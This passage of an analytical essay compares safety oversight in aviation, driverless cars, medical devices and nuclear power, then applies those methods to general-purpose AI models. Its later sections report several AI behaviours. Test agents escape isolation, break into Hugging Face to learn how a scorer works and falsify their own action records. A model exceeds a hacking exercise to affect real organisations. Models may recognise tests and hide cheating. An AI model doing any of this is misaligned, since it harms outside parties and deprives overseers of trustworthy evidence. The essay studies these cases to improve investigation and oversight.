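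**Trained operators.** Pilots practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers. Lala and colleagues doubt that ordinary drivers could take over from a computer within a fraction of a second, and suggest that manufacturers skip designs that rely on this. But removing the driver leaves other people to deal with the car. In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, complained of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. He said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that those crews do not bring extra people to move a car.

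Aviation licenses both pilots and the dispatchers who plan airline flights, but no comparable federal licence exists for the remote staff who advise driverless cars. Companies can, however, train these staff far better than anyone could train the public.

Two manufacturers, Airbus and Boeing, build most large airliners, so a regulator's specialists can get to know each design. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, from hundreds of companies. The agency can examine the riskiest products closely and the rest more lightly, but a product's risk is not always obvious beforehand.

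**Outside approval.** Some medical software also reaches patients without any approval. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the FDA had not reviewed it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues reported that, at the University of Michigan's hospital, the model missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A hospital can run such a test itself, as this one did, and a local test may reveal more than a national approval because patients differ from place to place, but few hospitals have a research team that can do it.

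**Shared data.** Hart describes aviation as an industry in which "anybody's accident is everybody's accident". Airlines don't advertise themselves as the safest, so they lose little by telling one another about their problems. Hart cites the 80 per cent fall in the American airline fatality rate since the mid-1990s as an example of what such collaboration can achieve. Car makers compete on safety, so they have more reason not to share their problems.

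Hart concedes that this competition has a benefit, because advertising makes buyers care about safety. Regulators can also make companies report events that they would not volunteer. But a compulsory report covers only what the regulator thought to ask for, whereas a pilot's confidential report can describe a problem that nobody anticipated. A more basic difficulty with medical AI is that failures can go unnoticed. When software misses a diagnosis and the patient dies, the death may look like the normal course of the illness, whereas an airliner crash is obvious.

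**Global rules.** Airliners need common rules because they routinely cross borders. A robotaxi may never leave its city, and traffic laws differ between countries anyway, so the American refusal to adopt the UN rules matters less than it would in aviation. But roads have no counterpart to Annex 13, under which the country where an airliner crashes involves the country that designed it in the investigation. If British inspectors find a fault in an American robotaxi, no similar treaty gives American investigators a place in the inquiry.

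### When failures are not independent

Aviation achieves very low failure rates largely by duplicating equipment, but duplicates help much less if they tend to fail together. For two parts, the rule is:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If the parts are independent, the last term is B's failure rate. If whatever disables A always disables B too, the term is 1 and the spare adds no protection.

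Hart's example is the Air France airliner that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. It had three heated tubes for measuring airspeed, and ice clogged all of them. Identical software can fail even more uniformly. In 2015 Boeing discovered in laboratory tests that a counter in the 787's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The aircraft has four main units. If someone had switched them on together, they would all have shut down together, and a fifth unit with the same software would have made no difference.

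An example with invented figures shows how this affects a fleet. Suppose a power cut puts out a city's traffic signals, and each of 3,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting stuck at one. If their mistakes are independent, about three get stuck, and the chance of more than ten is about 1 in 3,400. Now suppose 3,000 robotaxis run identical software, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden fault that strands all of them in a power cut. The expected number of stuck cars is still three, but the chance of more than ten is now 1 in 1,000, and in that case all 3,000 would get stuck and block the city.

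The backup may also fail if many cars get stuck at the same time. If 20 remote agents could each free a car in two minutes, they could handle three stuck cars at once, but 3,000 would take them five hours.

San Francisco had a milder version of this during a power cut on 20 December 2025. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote agent first. All the cars relied on the same group of agents, who fell behind when the power cut produced many requests at once. Cars held up traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

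Drones can fail together too. In December 2024, two Amazon delivery drones fell to the ground within minutes of each other at a test site in Oregon. According to NTSB records, light rain had caused faulty lidar readings, and the software falsely detected a landing and cut power to the propellers.

One large advantage of identical software is that a single update can repair every vehicle. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its whole fleet of 105 in July 2026 because the software might not detect heavy smoke. An operator could keep some cars on an older release so that a new fault would not strand them all, but those cars would miss the latest fixes.

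A regulator who limits only the failure rate per vehicle would rate the human drivers and the robotaxis in the example as equally safe. Robotaxis therefore need a second limit, on how many vehicles a single cause may disable. Aviation has needed this limit less because every airliner carries two pilots who can respond for themselves. But pilots can share a weakness too. Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX manuals, so crews everywhere were unprepared for the same failure.

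### A car with no brake pedal

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla only had to certify for itself that the car met every applicable federal safety standard, whereas an aircraft manufacturer would have needed the FAA's approval before carrying passengers. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, and its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) estimates that the inquiry covers 1,000 vehicles.

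Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, points out that self-certification is the normal American procedure, not a shortcut Tesla invented. It works well for requirements that anyone can check on a finished car. If a manufacturer misstates a stopping distance, NHTSA can buy the car and measure the distance itself. It works less well when the manufacturer also decides which standards apply. The brake standard states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", and the Cybercab has no visible foot control. NHTSA wants to know how far Tesla relied on treating such rules as inapplicable to a car without a driver.

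A week later NHTSA issued a Special Order with 21 requests, which Tesla had to answer under oath. Failing to answer fully and truthfully carries penalties of up to $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). One question was whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the car. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and then marked its entire answer confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot judge Tesla's reasoning. In October Tesla's engineering chief said the company aimed to start selling Cybercabs to the public by the end of the year (*Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe*, Claims Journal, 2026).

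In June 2022, Zoox certified that its vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards. InsideEVs reports that a NHTSA inspection then found "multiple noncompliances". In August 2025, NHTSA exempted the vehicles already on the road and closed its investigation. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that they met the standards, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

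That same month, Zoox applied for permission to run a commercial service, and got it about eleven months later. NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028 because it judged the vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox Wins First US Approval for Paid Robotaxis Without Human Controls* (2026) lists the terms. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but may not sell them to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates, and keep its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems.

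This is closer to aircraft certification, because the regulator decides before the service starts. Morrison said that the vehicle's systems exceeded the requirements NHTSA had waived, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would "operate appropriately". NHTSA will therefore issue Operational Authorizations, which can expand as the technology matures.

No federal standard yet covers the driving itself. The Cybercab inquiry could settle whether the car needs a brake pedal and still leave open whether it brakes at the right moment. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that on 9 October the agency began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition rests on three video links, so it proves little so far. But it illustrates the difference between the two questions, because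 it covers Tesla's Model Y robotaxis, which have a steering wheel and a brake pedal, as well as the Cybercab.

NHTSA is rewriting the standards. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency has begun work on eight sets of rules in the past year, including those on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors. It adds that the existing standards stay in force until the agency finishes. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles while keeping the requirements for braking performance. Smart Cities Dive reports that NHTSA will also speed up exemptions and work with a consortium on national standards for automated vehicles.

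NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for driving and tests to measure them, and hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Morrison wants the standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can be certain whether a vehicle meets them. Objective standards are fair to manufacturers and make self-certification workable, but a company that knows exactly what a test contains can train its software to pass it.

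Outside approval can fail too. Lala and colleagues blame self-certification for the treatment of MCAS on the 737 MAX, but Boeing's employees used authority that the FAA had delegated and could have withdrawn. The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to use its own authority well. NHTSA would have the same problem if Congress gave it the power to approve driving software now.

### Licensing a machine like a pilot

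Another proposal borrows from the way aviation approves pilots. *To Certify or Qualify AI* (Krueger, Wortham and Szajnfarber) contrasts this with the way aviation approves aircraft. Engineers must test an aircraft in every environment where it might operate, and its certificate stays valid as long as the owner maintains the aircraft and makes no major alterations. A pilot could face endless situations, so an examiner tests the pilot's judgement on a sample of them. Pilots also take new tests every year, because nobody can tell objectively whether a pilot has changed.

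This is attractive for automated driving, where nobody can list every situation either. But a short test works for people only because examiners already know a lot about them. An examiner can assume, without testing it, that a pilot who handles an engine failure well at 3,000 feet will almost certainly handle one at 4,000 feet, and will not mistake a billboard for a runway.

The test depends heavily on that background knowledge, as an invented example shows. Suppose 95 per cent of candidates are competent and almost never fail a scenario, while the other 5 per cent fail one scenario in ten. An incompetent candidate has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 scenarios in a row, so if a candidate passes all 30, the chance that they are incompetent falls from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

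A licensing test like a pilot's can miss a kind of fault that is common in software but rare in people. Suppose a driving system handles 999 kinds of situation perfectly and always fails in one, such as when a lit advertisement stands beside a traffic signal. If all the kinds are equally common, the system has a 97 per cent chance of passing a test of 30 randomly chosen scenarios. The examiner would learn almost nothing about the fault, and the licence would allow it into every car in the fleet, whereas a bad pilot who passes endangers one aircraft at a time.

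The best reply is that examiners can test software far more thoroughly than they can test a person. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, the system above would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection. Examiners could keep the scenarios secret and repeat the test for each release, since a version number shows when the software has changed. But this helps only if the scenarios include lit advertisements and the simulator renders them accurately, whereas an examiner testing a human would not need to think of advertisements at all.

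Besides passing an examination, American airline pilots generally need 1,500 hours of flying experience to qualify, and they start in smaller aircraft with fewer passengers. This gradual approach transfers to autonomous systems better than the examination does, and Zoox's expandable authorizations follow it. A company earns wider permission through its record under narrower conditions, and a regulator can suspend the permission for the whole fleet after one serious error.

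### Medical devices

Medical regulators handle frequently changing software better than aviation regulators do. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a manufacturer's changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the product, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

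Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a new camera and release it without fresh approval, provided that the new version still finds at least 900 cases in a fixed set of 1,000 photographs of diseased eyes. A similar plan for a robotaxi could cover new maps and a retrained pedestrian detector, but a move to a snowy city would need fresh approval.

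The method is weaker when a change to one part affects another, as in the release that led to Waymo's school bus violations. A plan for a car would have to require testing the whole vehicle after every change. Much medical software also advises a doctor who has time to disagree, a protection that a driverless car lacks.

Medical regulation is not uniformly strict, either. The FDA clears most AI devices because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. Community Jameel's *Stratospheric safety standards* describes a project by Marzyeh Ghassemi and Julie Shah of MIT, who think medicine could use aviation as a model for protecting marginalised patients from biased AI.

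### Nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators oversee few plants and study each one in depth. The United States has about 95 power reactors, and federal inspectors work full time at the plants. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and work out what happens if each safety system then works or fails. They use records from many plants to estimate how often a single cause disables both a safety system and its duplicate, rather than assuming that the two fail independently.

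This analysis suits the parts of a robotaxi service that every car depends on, such as the update system, the mobile network and the remote assistance centre. A large operator has only a few of these, so it can study each in depth. The analysis is designed to find the kind of overload that occurred in San Francisco, which aviation's vehicle-by-vehicle calculation could easily miss.

The method is much less useful for driving. A reactor contains pumps and valves with decades of failure records, on a site the operator controls. A car's perception software may have a different failure rate after every release, and nobody can list everything the car might encounter on a street. A reactor costs billions of dollars, so a long safety analysis adds little to the price. The same analysis could cost more than a small company's whole fleet of delivery robots.

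Even at a nuclear plant, engineers can leave a hazard off the list or underestimate it. The operator of Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The tsunami in March 2011 was about 14 metres high, and it left only one of the plant's 13 backup generators working for six reactors. Many of the generators were in basements that flooded together.

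## How far do these methods apply to general-purpose AI models?

A large language model is software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text. Unlike nuclear engineers, its developer can't list most of the events that could start an accident, because users decide what the model does. Assurance before release is therefore much weaker for these models than for aircraft or cars. Investigation methods apply better, since a model's work can leave a detailed written record, but so far developers mostly decide who can read it.

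### Open-ended use, misuse and tests

The same model can summarise a contract, give medical advice or run as an agent that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to use safety cases for the most capable models, says that it is particularly hard to predict whether and how these models will cause harm because their uses are open-ended and their inner workings are opaque.

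An operational design domain can confine a delivery robot to certain crossings. The developer of a general-purpose model can't limit the questions people ask in the same way, but can limit what an agent can access, for example by letting it read a calendar but not send email. These limits are the nearest equivalent to an operational design domain, and they protect people only if the agent can't get around them.

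Failure rates from testing are less informative for general-purpose models than for cars, because people search for ways to misuse a model, while pedestrians don't look for conditions in which a car will fail to detect them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model should refuse to help build a weapon, but it answers one in a million wordings of the request. A tester who tries 30,000 random wordings has a 97 per cent chance of finding none that works. An attacker who uses software to try three million has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and can then publish it for others to copy.

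A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. If it did not, 3,000 clean tests would show, by the rule of three, that it misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000. But if the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 300 are informative, the testers may not know which ones they are, and the bound rises to one in 100.

### From proposals to risk reports

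*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues in 2024, described four kinds of argument for a safety case. A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Arguing from inability is simplest, but it stops working as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published that October, concluded that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases but would probably need research breakthroughs to write safety cases for future systems.

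Developers have since published long risk reports that serve much the same purpose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received unredacted drafts, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic wrote another report for its Claude Opus 4.6 model. METR found the evidence in that report generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

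Some specialists in conventional safety assurance think the AI field should use more of their methods. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reworks earlier sketches of safety cases for models that might deceive their developers or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Better structure would help, but it would not change who decides whether to accept the case. A developer that writes a risk report and decides that the risk is low enough is close to certifying itself.

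### One argument taken apart

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, runs to 186 pages and covers three threats, of which misalignment has the most formal treatment, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The argument has eight claims, which fall into three groups:

- **The models are probably not dangerous.** They are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed (Claim 1). The misalignment Anthropic knows about has a low expected harm (Claim 2). Severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is very unlikely (Claim 3), and the kind that appears only in certain contexts has a low expected harm (Claim 4).
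- **Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.** This is "likely" for known or context-dependent misalignment (Claim 5), but only "somewhat likely" for unknown, pervasive misalignment (Claim 6). The safeguards include monitoring, code review and isolated computers.
- **Nothing important is missing.** Anthropic has considered enough threats (Claim 7), and the risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into a model is low (Claim 8).

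The safeguards are weakest against unknown, pervasive misalignment, so the argument relies heavily on Claim 3. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways and draws a separate conclusion from each about how likely such misalignment is. The last column lists possible weaknesses.

| Support for Claim 3 | Anthropic's verdict | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely | Newer models may differ, or earlier problems may have gone unnoticed |
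| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely | The experiments may not resemble ordinary training |
| The way Anthropic trained these models | Somewhat unlikely | Nobody fully understands how training shapes behaviour |
| An alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely | The models may recognise that they are being tested |

None of the four supports a verdict of "very unlikely" by itself, so the claim depends on how well they reinforce one another. The weakest assumption is that the models' behaviour under assessment is a good guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 20 per cent chance of severe misalignment, and the assessment would detect it 90 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If the model often recognises tests, so that the assessment would detect misalignment only 30 per cent of the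 time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 15 per cent.

The safeguards might fail for the same reason, because a model that can tell when it is being assessed might also be able to tell when a monitor is likely to miss something. If the safeguards would stop 60 per cent of catastrophes in the good case, the remaining risk is about 1 per cent. If they stopped only 20 per cent with a model that can detect assessment, the remaining risk would be about 12 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a reader should not treat the claims about testing and safeguards as independent. Anthropic itself lists undetected evaluation awareness and stronger covert capabilities among the argument's limitations.

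Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the risk report, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These results weaken any argument that relies on models staying within the bounds of a task, though they don't refute the claim that expected harm is low, since none of the harm was catastrophic.

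Outside reviewers have had uneven access to Anthropic's evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the public report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR saw extensive private data for another section, on AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report could not easily have checked.

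### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but they communicated, reached the internet and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

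OpenAI investigated with help from outside security advisers, and also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the access these three had. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in depth with nine researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

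About 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many of the exercises were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat.

The investigators' most useful finding was why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents had worked out early on how to produce the required answers, though someone who saw only which systems they entered might think they were after those answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had found the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone.

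Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that it made errors they did not notice for some time, and that they cannot rule out that it misled them. The agents could also tamper with the evidence, whereas a mechanical fault such as a jammed rudder valve does not alter the flight recorder. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of what it did. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

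### What the outsiders could not ask

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents' behaviour. They did not cover how that behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were effective, or how well OpenAI had responded. The response matters because OpenAI had several earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised them that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. The staff made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later.

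Monitoring raised alarms, but nobody with the authority to stop the tests understood what they meant. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An air accident investigator would ask who knew what on 27 June, what the instructions were for stopping a run, and what would have been lost by stopping. OpenAI says it is still reviewing these matters itself. The outsiders examined the agents but not the company. Outside review was also incomplete in the Cruise case, where lawyers examined the company's disclosures but not its safety engineering.

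The public also has only OpenAI's account of the training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models in some training runs received rewards after exploiting parts of their environment, which can reinforce that behavior. If these rewards are the main cause, isolating the test computers better would contain the problem but not remove it.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information other than the terms of the engagement. Wijk and colleagues write that they mention every important redaction and stand by their conclusions. But they also admit that some of their editorial decisions took into account the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" instead,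 by law if necessary. The criticism is fair, and an investigator with legal powers would not have to worry about future invitations. But without OpenAI's invitation, there would have been no independent account.

### What an incident report should record

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent received. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think as people do. In the Hugging Face case, rewards for cheating would be a system factor, an impossible exercise would be a contextual factor, and the mistaken belief about the scorer would be a cognitive error, and each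 would call for a different remedy.

Investigators need more than a news story or a company's summary to tell these causes apart. Ezell and colleagues separate what every report should contain from what the developer should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Logs with sensitive details removed | Complete inputs, outputs and written reasoning, with times |
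| System | Exact model and system version, and settings needed for a rerun | Training records, a log of changes, and secure access to the model |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | Each action it attempted, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds the agent's memory, its permissions and its connections to other agents. The Hugging Face incident supports this addition, since investigators could not have learned from one agent's log why it joined an attack that others had organised. The incident also shows how hard a rerun could be. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so investigators need the random seed to reproduce one agent's output. To reproduce 1,200 agents that were responding to one another, they would also need every message to arrive at the same moment as in the original run.

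An agent's written reasoning is valuable, but Ezell and colleagues point out that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators should therefore compare it with what the agent did, and check it with a rerun where possible.

Investigators may never find an incident if the developer deletes its logs too soon. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, which staff found only in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers'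 inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If a similar limit had applied to the tests, the transcript of the January incident would have been deleted before August. Longer storage reduces privacy when the logs contain customers' conversations, so Ezell and colleagues suggest extending it for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

Logs also miss harm that happens outside the logged system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. The paper found no widely used AI equivalent of aviation's near-miss reporting systems.

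### Reporting and audit laws

Sidhu and colleagues compare laws that require developers to report serious events. The New York deadline comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Law | In effect | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
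| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same, using California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | "Serious incidents" | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |

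The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers negotiated a postponement. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The EU defines a "serious incident" as one that causes actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property, so near misses don't count. California's definition also requires death, injury or a catastrophe, except when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. That deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

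It is debatable whether the Hugging Face break-in would count. Nobody was injured. The agents did research ways to falsify their records, and the exercise was designed to test hacking, not deception. But Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A lawyer could argue that they were trying to fool a scorer, not OpenAI. Whether an incident counts should not depend on that distinction when the agents' own developer calls it a "warning shot". A simpler rule would require a report whenever an agent gains access to a system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

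Illinois goes further on outside checks by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law, SB 315, was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures for stopping a dangerous test, which METR could not examine at OpenAI. But an annual audit may come months after an incident, and none of these laws creates a permanent investigator like the NTSB.

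### Failures too severe to learn from

All of this assumes that somebody will be able to use the lessons. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the approach to risks that threaten humanity's survival "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A future AI system could do harm that society cannot undo, such as killing most people or permanently taking control from them.
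2. Tests and safety cases cannot rule this out before the system is in use.
3. The first such failure might come without a smaller one that reveals the same cause.
4. An investigation protects people only if they are still able to change later systems.

If all four are true, investigation cannot be the main protection against such failures. As with other irreversible hazards, developers would have to make a convincing case beforehand that the system is safe, or not build it.

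The fourth premise is hard to dispute. The first is a forecast, and no incident so far comes close to confirming it. The agents in July cooperated and got around technical controls, which such a catastrophe might require, but breaking into a company is far from taking control of a society. The plausibility of the second premise depends on the model. Tests can support a strong argument from inability if a system plainly lacks the necessary abilities, but the premise is more plausible if the system has them and can recognise a test.

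Most of the practical disagreement is about the third premise. Smaller incidents do happen and can lead to changes. After July, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, tightened the isolation of its tests and put more computing power into monitoring agents' written reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Painter (2026) raised the subject with Congress in September in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

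Warnings help only if people act on them promptly. If each failure of a certain kind has a 2 per cent chance of being catastrophic, developers who remove the cause after the first failure face a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, and those who wait for five failures face a chance of about 10 per cent. OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

The calculation also assumes that the small failures and the catastrophe have the same cause, which may be false. A model that is good at concealing its actions would produce few visible incidents, so the incidents people study come mostly from models that conceal badly. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes in capability or behaviour with scale as a limitation, and a remedy that works on today's models might fail after such a change. Repairs can also remove the warning signs without removing the danger. Ezell and colleagues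 describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating.

Small incidents are therefore better evidence about some defences than others. Clearer authority to stop a test, stronger isolation and logs that agents cannot alter would help against many kinds of failure, including some that nobody has seen. July's incident is much weaker evidence about whether developers could detect a more capable model that behaved perfectly until it had a chance to do irreversible harm. Developers can study that problem without waiting for an accident by training a model to conceal a harmful aim and asking a separate team to find it. If the team fails, the detection method is inadequate, but even if it succeeds, the developers still have to show that a model which acquired such an aim by itself would be as easy to catch.
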